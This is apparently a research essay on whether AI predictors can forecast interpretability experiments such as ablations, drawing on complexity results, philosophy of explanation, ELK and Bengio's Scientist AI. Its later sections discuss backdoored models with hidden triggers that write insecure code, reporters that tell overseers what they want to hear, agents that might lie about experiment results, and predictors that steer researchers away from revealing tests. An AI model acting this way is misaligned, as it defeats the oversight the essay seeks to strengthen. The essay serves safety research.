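This is probably the clearest success for forecasting an ablation from weights alone. The random heads are a slightly weak comparison because they can come from any layer, while the selected heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. But the control tasks largely address the concern that removing so many heads from those layers would damage any task. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, but removing the selected heads still had a larger effect than both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

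The forecast is also coarse. It covers only whether accuracy on a relation will fall, not how far, and it applies to removing dozens of heads at once, which probably removes most of the backups too. Elhelo and Geva found 25 previously unreported heads in GPT-2 Small that do similar work to the known name-copying heads. If some of them are backups, removing one known head would do less damage than its weights suggest.

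The readings also leave out the query-key matrix, so they describe what a head does if it attends to a token and not whether it will. In the Paris example, a head's direct contribution to the logit difference is roughly

attention to "Paris" × (M[Paris, France] − M[Paris, Italy])

The weights give the second factor, but the first depends on the vectors that earlier layers produce, so the predictor has to run those layers or guess. Elhelo and Geva note that the method also works poorly in early layers, ignores the heads' bias terms and can describe only tasks that consist of pairs of single tokens. Most of its readings do, however, also hold for names that span several tokens.

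Elhelo and Geva also looked for patterns without choosing a task first. They gave GPT-4o the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and asked it to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, such as a head that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". It agreed with human judgement about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether such descriptions predict the results of ablations.

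### Reading what fine-tuning changed

For a model with a planted behaviour, the most informative thing about the weights may be how they differ from the original model's. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made many fine-tuned models with known changes and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When a researcher adds the adapter to another fine-tuned version of the same model, that version describes how fine-tuning changed it. The descriptions were accurate in two settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts.

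This could help where forecasts from other models fail. In the earlier example of a planted security flaw, a predictor could use a description such as "writes insecure code when a user mentions this company" to identify which prompts and steering vectors should produce results.

The method doesn't meet the "no run at all" standard, because the fine-tuned model has to run with the adapter to produce the description. It also depends on training examples that resemble the real case. Goel and colleagues describe both settings as proofs of concept, and a behaviour that nobody planted on purpose could look quite different.

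### What complexity theory rules out

Researchers often want to find an intervention with a certain result, for example the fewest neurons whose removal changes an answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many such searches are hard. Their results are for MLPs, with single neurons as the parts. These are the main ones for a network's behaviour on given inputs:

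| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which u or fewer neurons give the same output on their own? | NP-complete |
| Which u or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete |
| Which k or fewer neurons, patched from input y, give y's output when all the others have their activations from x? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a group H? | coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small |
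| Which circuit gives the same output and includes at least one neuron that it is known to need? | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (coNP-complete problems are equally hard, but a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no".) Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For the first three questions, no efficient method can guarantee finding a set with at most some fixed number more neurons than the smallest. The questions are at least as hard, and probably harder, when a circuit must match the network on all possible inputs.

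An individual ablation is still easy to forecast, because once the researcher has chosen the neurons and the input, a single forward pass gives the answer in polynomial time. The search is hard because there are so many possible sets of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion sets of five. A predictor that could forecast every ablation perfectly and instantly would save the forward passes, but the researcher would still have to find the right set, so in the worst case these searches would remain intractable.

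Some useful searches are still feasible. If researchers suspect that 20 heads include a mechanism and its backups, they can test every combination with about a million forward passes. The last question in the table is easy because the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons. Researchers can answer it by switching neurons off one at a time until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. Adolfi and colleagues think that common circuit-finding methods succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why they often return circuits with unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also covers circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

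The hardness results also apply only to the worst case. They show that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but trained networks may not be among them. The logic problem SAT is NP-complete too, yet good software solves many large instances that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate several of their problems into SAT and use that software.

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst case, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This is fairly weak evidence, since those methods also give different results for simpler reasons unrelated to computational difficulty, such as the choice of metric or replacement value. A better test would use networks small enough to search exhaustively, such as the smallest of the 84 transformers that Khan and colleagues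 built from known programs. If fast methods usually found the smallest circuit there, the worst case would be a poor guide to trained networks, at least small ones.

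## Whether a correct forecast amounts to having done the interpretability

Even if a predictor could forecast the result of every ablation, researchers would still have to search for the right set of neurons, so forecasting can't replace all of their work. How much it replaces depends on what "having done the interpretability" means.

For the John and Mary sentences, one researcher might be able to predict how removing any head or set of heads would change the answer. Another might have a short description of the mechanism, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. This description is far shorter than the list of all possible ablation results, and many of those results follow from it. A third researcher might have explained the mechanism so that other people can test the explanation and use it to change the model.

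One person often achieves all of this, but it is possible to achieve some of it without the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that a zip file, though shorter than the original file, gives anyone more understanding. Similarly, a system might forecast the results of interventions very well without explaining why they turn out as they do.

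### The argument that prediction is enough

A case for counting a good predictor as having done the interpretability runs as follows:

1. To understand a mechanism is to know what interventions on it would do.
2. The predictor knows this for an open-ended range of interventions.
3. So the predictor understands the mechanism.

The idea that understanding is knowledge of interventions draws on the philosopher James Woodward. He holds that an explanation must show why a result was likely and also answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different (Woodward 1997). His approach works well for the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the strength of that field and also the field the wire would have if someone bent it into a loop. The wire's colour has no place in the explanation, because repainting the wire wouldn't change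 the field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines C as a cause of E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention here is a manipulation that affects E only through C. Activation patching fits this definition unusually well because the researcher changes only one vector.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering into one theory. It describes the task of interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network's low-level details. Suppose the proposed algorithm for completing "Paris is the capital of" first identifies the city and then looks up its country, and a researcher thinks the vector at "Paris" in layer 10 holds the city. Setting the city to Rome in the algorithm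 gives "Italy". If patching in the Rome vector also makes the network answer "Italy", and the match holds for other cities, then the algorithm is a faithful simplification in this respect. The evidence for this consists entirely of correct forecasts about interventions. But Geiger and colleagues also want the algorithm to be intelligible, which correct forecasts cannot establish.

Philosophers who study mechanisms raise a different objection, that a correct causal claim about inputs and outputs doesn't yet describe a mechanism. A randomised trial, for example, can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver calls even the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of nerve impulses a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular process that opens and closes them.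 Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

The drug-trial objection is strongest against forecasts of prompt edits, such as those in the CHIVE study. Knowing that renaming a parameter removes an error is like knowing that the drug works. The objection is weaker against forecasts of patches and ablations, since these concern the parts between input and output. A pharmacologist who could predict the effect of blocking any enzyme or receptor would know a lot about how the drug works.

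The forecasts also have to be about the right interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. In some places, only the direction changes the output. The replacement shows what the network itself does, so the direction's effect there is just something that someone can make the network do. A predictor could therefore forecast every steering experiment correctly and still not know how the network normally produces its answers.

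### A table, a hidden run and a good guess

The claim that the predictor knows about an open-ended range of interventions is easiest to test on extreme cases. Imagine a table that lists the result of every patch from one of 100 cities to another, at each of 32 layers and 5 token positions. Its 1,584,000 entries are all correct, but none of them covers a 101st city or a patch at two positions together. On Woodward's account, a generalisation explains more if it holds over a wider range of interventions, and the table covers only the ones it lists. The law of gravitation, for example, holds far more widely than Hooke's law, which relates a spring's force to its extension and fails once the spring is stretched too far.

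A complete table would be harder to dismiss. It would answer every what-if question, so the argument implies that it has understanding, which seems absurd for a list. But nobody could build one, because the 1,024 attention heads of LLaMA-7B give about 10³⁰⁸ different sets to ablate on a single prompt, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that forecasts well over such a range must either use regularities or compute each result on request.

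A predictor that secretly runs the target does the latter. It is always right, over an unlimited range, so it satisfies both premises. But if this counted as understanding, anyone who downloaded a model's weights and ran them would have finished interpreting it. In a very similar case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation" of its output. This record exists for every network and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

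The hidden run also shows that a useful description of the mechanism has to be shorter than the model's weights, as well as shorter than the list of results. The weights of LLaMA-7B take up roughly 13 gigabytes, so they are already far shorter than a list of 10³⁰⁸ results.

Counting arithmetic operations can sometimes rule out the possibility that a predictor ran the experiment internally. If a forecast takes a hundredth of the operations the experiment takes, and nobody stored the answer beforehand, the predictor must be using some regularity. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned copy of the target model can't pass this check because it has as many weights as the target.

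The last test case is a predictor that is right only about typical models. It might forecast that steering towards a one-word answer works best in the late layers, which is correct for many networks it has never examined. Similarly, a doctor who understands human anatomy can say that a new patient's heart is on the left, but would say the same about one of the rare people whose heart is on the right. The predictor knows what interventions would do to a typical network, but not whether the target is typical.

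| Predictor | Does it know what interventions would do? | Does it have a short description? | Does it give people an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of results | Only those in the table | No | No, only results they can check one by one |
| Hidden run of the target | Yes, all of them | No, it needs all the weights | No, only a record of the arithmetic |
| Knowledge of typical models | Yes, where the target is typical | Yes, of what networks share | Yes, if it can state the rule it used |

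The argument is therefore strongest when a predictor correctly forecasts how this particular target responds to a wide range of interventions, using much less computation than running the target would take. Such a predictor probably contains some compressed description of the mechanism, but people may have gotten only forecasts from it.

Whether a correct forecast is enough for understanding depends partly on who has to understand. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that understanding requires at least a model that gives sufficiently accurate predictions, but not language or anything like human mental states. In one of its examples, an intelligence service as a whole may understand something even though the necessary model is distributed across files, algorithms and clerks. By this reasoning, a laboratory with an opaque predictor on its servers could understand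 a network that none of its employees understands. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes the stricter view that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

Prediction can also test explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls it the strongest form of evaluation and gives an example from machine translation, in which a model may use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or may use gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, and only their different predictions about unfamiliar inputs can settle which one should guide an intervention. A predictor that supplied the correct results without an explanation would help people choose between the two explanations they already have, but it wouldn't have produced either one.

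There is some evidence that knowing the mechanism matters most on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct. One of their methods checks whether the model has carried out the key steps of a known mechanism, and the other uses the values of the variables in those steps. On inputs unlike the ones they had used before, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. The researchers read these features from the model's activations and predicted its behaviour rather than the results of interventions. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a good record on familiar experiments will carry over to unfamiliar ones unless the predictor has captured the mechanism.

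### The argument that forecasting saves nothing

The opposite argument grants that good forecasts are possible and denies that they save any work:

1. The results of interpretability experiments depend on facts peculiar to the target.
2. Nobody can obtain those facts without examining the target.
3. So a good forecast presupposes the work it was supposed to save.

A thought experiment supports the claim about peculiar facts. Models A and B have the same design and the same published description, and their weights are identical except for one constant. Each contains a neuron that computes

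ReLU(w · h − b)

where w · h is large only if the prompt mentions a certain company. In A, the threshold b is so high that the neuron never becomes active. In B, the threshold is lower, so the neuron becomes active when the company's name appears, and B then writes code with a security flaw. On prompts without the name, the two models always give the same answers.

A researcher plans to set this neuron to zero on coding prompts that mention the company. In A, nothing will change, because the neuron is already at zero. In B, suppose the share of flawed programs will fall by 90 percentage points. A predictor that has only the description and the models' ordinary answers has exactly the same information about both, so it must make the same forecast f for both. Whatever f is, the two errors add up to at least the difference between the results:

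|f − 0| + |f − 90| ≥ 90

At least one forecast is therefore wrong by 45 points or more. A more intelligent predictor with the same information would do no better, because that information doesn't distinguish the models.

Seeing the vectors passed between layers, and their gradients, wouldn't help the predictor tell A from B on prompts without the company's name. The neuron outputs zero on all of those prompts in both models, so the vectors and gradients are the same. The predictor needs the weights, the training history or a run on a prompt that contains the name.

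The predictor may still have an excellent record. Suppose one model in 100 has a trigger like this, and the question is whether setting the neuron to zero will change the code. The best forecast from the available information is 1% for every model. Its average Brier score is 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. But it gives only a 1% chance of a change in the one model with the trigger, where the change is certain.

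The thought experiment supports the claim about peculiar facts only for some experiments. Most interventions on ordinary prompts have the same result in A and B, so a correct prediction for one is also correct for the other. The results differ when the prompt contains the trigger or when an intervention pushes the neuron past its threshold.

The claim that someone must examine the target is weaker, partly because "examine" can mean different amounts of work. Billa ranked steering effects in one model using measurements from another, and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast the effects of prompt edits after reading a single response. Neither forecast involved studying the target's internals. Both relied on regularities that many models share, each of which someone has to discover only once.

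Forecasting could still save work even if both premises are true. Tides depend on the shape and depth of each harbour, and harbour authorities can't forecast them precisely without measuring the water level there. But a year or so of measurements is enough to forecast the tides for many years. A network with fixed weights is like a harbour that never changes, so researchers can use what they learn from a few thousand experiments to make millions of forecasts. If the developer fine-tunes the network, some of that knowledge may be out of date.

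The argument is strongest for hidden triggers, because the relevant fact may exist in only one model and nobody has done the work before.

### Knowledge that stays inside the predictor

The predictor may itself be a large neural network that nobody understands. A critic could then say that researchers have only moved the problem from the target network to the predictor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a general version of this worry.

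In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a possible plan. People approve the plan if the forecast video looks good. But a plan might lead to someone stealing the diamond and tampering with the camera so that the screen still shows the diamond. The forecast would be accurate, and people would approve the plan. To get the video right, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculation, but it outputs only the video.

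The obvious remedy is to train an additional part, called a reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would give those answers. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's calculations into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two give the same answers in training and differ exactly where people would be fooled. If the people supplying the answers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

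Suppose a predictor forecasts that removing a certain attention head will stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and researchers train the predictor to explain its forecasts, using published circuits as examples. It might learn to report the reasons behind its forecasts, or it might learn to write what an interpretability researcher would find convincing. The training data could favour the second outcome, because some published descriptions, such as that of the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, are inaccurate.

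A forecast about an ablation is easier to check than the diamond in the vault. People in the story can check on the diamond only through sensors that someone may have tampered with, whereas a researcher who doubts the forecast can run the ablation and get an exact, repeatable result. The ELK problem therefore mainly concerns the predictor's explanations, and questions that no single experiment can settle, such as whether a model is trying to deceive someone.

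Explanations may also be harder to get than forecasts. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more computation to train. If so, the best knowledge of biology might one day consist of large networks, and people would know only that the networks predict well. In the worst case they consider, the best predictor doesn't use familiar concepts such as "diamond". A model that predicts the results of ablations might likewise not represent anything that corresponds to "copies the name".

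Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, accepts that this problem remains unsolved but thinks a partial solution is enough for safety. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes training a predictor on statements in two formats. Verified facts are written as "X is true", and everything else as "someone wrote X". The predictor has to explain why someone wrote X, and one possible explanation is that X is true. To address the difference between the two reporters, people then ask their questions in the factual format, which is meant to elicit the predictor's own estimate rather than a prediction of what a person would write.

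Bengio treats the predictor as a classifier that returns true, false or unknown. He argues that at worst it will return "unknown" for a question it could have answered, but that people can trust it when it is highly confident. For uncertain events, they can ask whether the probability lies within a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, since that question has a definite answer. If the predictor can't determine that a plan is safe, people shouldn't carry it out.

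The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, so it doesn't establish how often a real predictor would be confidently wrong. Bengio worries most that the meaning of a statement could drift, so that "harm" no longer means the same thing in the system as it does to people. He thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the system's use of language with an ordinary language model's.

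His approach would suit interpretability fairly well, because researchers can produce any number of verified facts. The measured effect of an ablation can go in the factual format, while the claim that a head is a "name mover" should be recorded as something that someone wrote. But caution is less useful here than in a decision about safety. If the predictor answers "unknown" whenever researchers ask how a mechanism works, it doesn't mislead them, but they still have no explanation.

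### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, proposes a measure of how much an explanation explains. It grew out of work on a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list. Researchers had written several proofs, each giving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A proof that checks every possible input gives the best bound but is very long, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is short but useless. Shorter proofs with good bounds had to use more of the network's structure, so they seemed to contain more understanding.

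The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect such proofs to work for large networks, because they must allow for every way in which the parts could interact. It therefore replaces proof length and tightness with two quantities that apply to best guesses as well:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correctly guessed coin toss counts as one bit. The explanation's surprise is roughly the number of free choices it contains.

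The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
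| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values, so one of them must be TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but it makes the complete explanation possible.

This measure gives a hidden run no credit as an explanation. A predictor that ran the circuit on every input would forecast all 256 outputs correctly, but it would have to check 256 cases, as many as there are bits in the top row. A table of results can still be good enough if no other explanation has a lower total, for example when a network has memorised unrelated facts. To judge whether a better explanation might exist, the Alignment Research Center suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation used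 to produce the behaviour.

Opaque predictors tend to score badly on this measure. Suppose one forecasts 5,000 yes-or-no results, half of them "yes", and is right 80% of the time. If it states its confidence accurately, it reduces the surprise from 5,000 bits to about 3,610, a saving of 1,390. A rule with 16 yes-or-no entries that did equally well would be a real explanation, because it takes only 16 bits to describe. A network that needed billions of adjusted weights to make these forecasts would almost certainly take more bits to describe than it saved. It could achieve a net saving only if the same weights accounted for a vast number of other results.

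Surprise accounting doesn't require that people can read the explanation, and it covers only the behaviour someone has chosen to explain. The explanation with the lowest total surprise for why model B writes safe code on ordinary prompts could leave out the neuron with the trigger, since that neuron does nothing on those prompts. The Alignment Research Center plans to build its explanations during training, partly to account for such backdoors.

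### Matching the network step by step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard that is closer to what most interpretability researchers seem to want. For them, a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability concerns the network itself and not the software around it. It refers to things that really exist in the network, traces causes from input to output without gaps, and makes claims that an experiment could refute. They also distinguish between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

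sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where xᵢ is the network's activation and sᵢ is the activation that the explanation gives for that layer.

A predictor that forecasts only that a patch will produce "Italy" can be behaviourally faithful at best. The stronger standard applies only if it also forecasts the intermediate activations. If those forecasts were correct at every layer, including under interventions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would take this as evidence that the predictor had found roughly the network's own algorithm. Their reasoning comes from an argument in the philosophy of science that the success of theories such as relativity would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true.

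A hidden run passes this test perfectly because its activations are the network's activations, so matching activations can't be the only standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compact and to use the features the network has learned, which excludes a record of the arithmetic.

They would also not accept a predictor supported only by its track record. They compare it to an oracle, such as an AI that tells someone to buy a stock. The person might follow the advice because earlier tips were good, but facts about the company would be a better reason, especially if the AI could have aims of its own. Someone who knows only the record cannot tell why the next forecast might be wrong. With models A and B, the record would look excellent until a prompt mentioned the company.

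People may be unable to meet this standard for some networks. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but have no translation that people could understand. They conjecture that most or all of what matters in such systems is understandable with good enough explanations, and leave the arguments for and against this to future work. If the conjecture is false, forecasts might be all that people can get for parts of some networks.

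More than one explanation may also meet the standard. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which researchers produced two apparently valid explanations of the same model. They propose choosing between such explanations partly by virtues like simplicity and unification, which they find current methods often neglect. A predictor can't choose between two explanations by forecasting if both imply the same results.

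How precise an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system need much more precision. Purpose also determines whether a forecast is enough without an explanation. A researcher choosing which of 1,024 heads to ablate first can use such forecasts because the ablation will soon show whether they were right, but someone who must decide whether a model has a hidden trigger may never see the result that would prove the forecast wrong.

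## Using forecasts to choose experiments in alignment research

Any accurate predictor will do for a researcher who only wants to know which attention head to ablate next. In alignment research, it also matters whether the predictor has its own goals, because researchers may ask it about a model similar to itself or about its own successor. If the findings could affect those goals, the predictor could steer researchers away from the one experiment that would reveal a problem.

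In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a predictor without goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its proposed uses are to speed up science, block harmful actions by AI agents, and help find out whether anyone can safely build AI that is more intelligent than people. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers could trust a Scientist AI to help with the last of these, whereas an untrusted agent might give them code with back doors they can't detect.

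### An ablation as a true-or-false statement

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the predictor more formally. It takes a context x and a statement y, and returns

Q(y | x) = estimated probability that y is true, given x

An interpretability forecast fits this format. For example, y could be "Replacing the output of head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small with its mean over these 500 prompts lowers the average logit difference by at least 0.5". The context x would contain the prompts and perhaps the results of earlier ablations. Repeating the forecast with thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 2 would give a rough forecast of the effect's size. The training data separates facts from claims, as in Bengio's earlier proposal, and the measured result of an ablation counts as a fact.

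The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a broad prior on all the training data. If x includes the network's weights, the ideal probability is 0 or 1, and an answer of 0.7 reflects only logical uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor approaches the ideal with enough data and computation, but this is of little use to someone who wants forecasts in order to save computation.

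They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training takes no account of what its answers bring about. It trains on a fixed dataset, and nobody may reward a version, or choose it over another, because of what happened after people used its forecasts. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 10,000 of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed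 directly in practice.

The theorem protects interpretability research less than it protects the chatbot's users. A disinterested predictor has no incentive to conceal a hidden trigger, but one wrong forecast may be enough to miss it, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

### Who runs the experiments

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The Scientist AI forms several theories that fit the data and proposes experiments to tell them apart. People then "perform or simulate" the experiments, and the results join the data. The best experiments are those with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

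information gain = H(result) − average H(result | theory)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If every theory implies a definite result, the second term is zero. An ablation with a 50% chance of a large effect then provides 1 bit of information, and one with a 1% chance provides 0.08 bits.

There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so the plan includes a separate network, trained using simulated results, that proposes promising ones. To simulate a result, the system picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory from those it rates as plausible, and samples a result from that theory's predictions. It repeats this many times to train a second network to estimate information gain quickly.

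This saves a lot of computation, but the estimates are only as accurate as the theories. If the Scientist AI wrongly gives a probability of 0.1% to the theory that a certain neuron matters, the ablation that would correct this error has an expected gain of 0.011 bits, about 1/63 of the gain from an ablation with a 20% chance of a large effect. The system would rarely propose it, so the error could remain through many rounds of experiments.

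In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that people or explicit, audited code would act, and they leave the design of a tool-using Scientist AI to later work. This doesn't settle who would run thousands of ablations, or whose report of the results to believe. A laboratory might well give the job to ordinary AI agents. Under the paper's rules, an agent's report that an ablation had no effect should then enter the data as a claim, since the agent may have made a mistake or lied. A researcher who doubts the report can rerun the ablation.

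### What an experiment is worth

Information gain measures how much an experiment teaches, whether or not anyone needs to know it. For choosing what to run, a better measure is the expected improvement in a decision:

value = expected payoff of deciding after the result − expected payoff of deciding now

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to study a head in detail. If the head matters, the study gains four days of work overall, and if it doesn't, the study wastes one day. Let p be the forecast probability that the head matters, and suppose an ablation would settle it. Without the ablation, the researcher should study the head if 4p is greater than 1 − p. The ablation then has a probability of 1 − p of saving a wasted day. If the researcher would otherwise skip the head, it has a probability of p of rescuing a gain of four days. In both cases,

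value = min(4p, 1 − p)

| Forecast | Best decision without the ablation | Value of the ablation, in days | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Skip the head | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 20% | Either | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 50% | Study the head | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 99% | Study the head | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An ablation is more valuable when the forecast is uncertain than when it is confident, because a confidently predicted result will probably not change the decision. If running and checking the ablation takes an hour, it is worth doing at forecast probabilities of 20% and 50% but not at 1% or 99%. Its value peaks at 20%, while information gain peaks at 50%, so ranking experiments by value can lead to different choices than ranking them by information gain.

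The value of an experiment also depends on the stakes. Suppose we are deciding whether to release a model. Releasing one with a hidden trigger does damage equivalent to losing 1,000 days, and holding back a safe one loses 50. If p is the forecast probability of a trigger, an experiment that would settle the question is worth min(1,000p, 50(1 − p)) days. At a forecast of 1%, that is 10 days, or 250 times as much as in the first example. An hour-long experiment would be worthwhile unless the forecast was below about 0.0125%.

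All of this assumes the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes forecast at 1% happen about 1% of the time. If they happen 10% of the time, the ablation in the first row is worth 0.4 days, and the researcher was wrong to skip it.

### Searching 1,000 ablations

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate ablations, of which 20 have an effect large enough to matter. A predictor correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Both rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how well a language model predicts the results of ablations, but they seem plausible given how well language models forecast other machine-learning experiments.

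| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Doesn't matter | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only one in seven flagged ablations matters, so any single flag is probably wrong. But running all 114 flagged ablations finds 16 of the 20 that matter, whereas 114 random runs would find about 2. Finding 16 by running ablations in random order would take about 763 runs on average, so the predictor saves about 650 runs, or 85%.

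Skipping runs may not be worth the effort when each experiment is a forward pass on a small network, and gradient-based screening does the same job for single components in a handful of passes. Forecasts are more useful when each result requires hundreds of long responses, or when the list of candidates is much longer. For example, 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. If 20 of those pairs matter and the error rates stay the same, the predictor flags almost 50,000 pairs to catch 16, so only about one flagged pair in 3,100 matters. For long lists, reducing false alarms is much more important than catching the last few effects.

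### Showing that nothing is there

Now suppose the researcher wants to know what the predictor missed. Four important ablations remain among the 886 that it didn't flag, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The probability that n random runs miss all four is

(886 − n)(885 − n)(884 − n)(883 − n) / (886 × 885 × 884 × 883)

It takes 467 further runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the remaining four, about four times as many as it took to find the first 16. Finding all four with the same probability takes 875, nearly the whole list.

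Safety claims often have this form. To say that a model has no hidden trigger is to say that none of a long list of experiments would reveal one, and a single exception makes the claim false. Suppose exactly one ablation in the 1,000 matters, and the predictor has the same error rates. The researcher runs the 100 or so flagged ablations first and then continues at random:

| Wanted chance of finding it | Runs with the predictor | Runs without it | Saving |
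|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 800 | 88% |
| 95% | 775 | 950 | 18% |
| 99% | 955 | 990 | 4% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Forecasts save the most work when researchers are searching for effects and the least when they need to show that there are none. Ranking the unflagged ablations by their predicted probability of having an effect would improve the results in the middle rows, but only if the ranking is still informative among ablations with low predicted probabilities, which is where the predictor would be wrong about an unusual model.

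Forecasts still provide some evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a trigger. If the 100 flagged ablations turn up nothing, that chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 860 more runs.

If the predictor caught 99% of important ablations instead of 80%, running only the flagged ones would lower the chance of a trigger to 0.1%, but the researcher would need a reason to believe that the predictor was that accurate.

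### Spot checks

Researchers can test a predictor by running a random sample of the experiments that its forecasts suggested weren't worth running. These spot checks are good at exposing bad calibration. If a predictor gives each of 100 ablations a 10% chance of having a large effect, about 10 should have one, and usually between 4 and 16 will. If 30 do, the forecasts are far too low.

Spot checks are much worse at showing that nothing was missed. In the example with 886 unflagged ablations, 100 spot checks have only a 38% chance of finding any of the four that matter. If they find none, there could still be as many as 24 misses at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, n checks without a hit put the rate below about 3/n at that level. Showing that the rate is below 0.0125%, the level at which the release decision no longer justified an experiment, would take about 24,000 checks without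 a hit.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same asymmetry when they discuss how to test their own predictor. Researchers could train many versions of it and search for dangerous ones. Finding many at one level of training loss would refute the claim that dangerous versions are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

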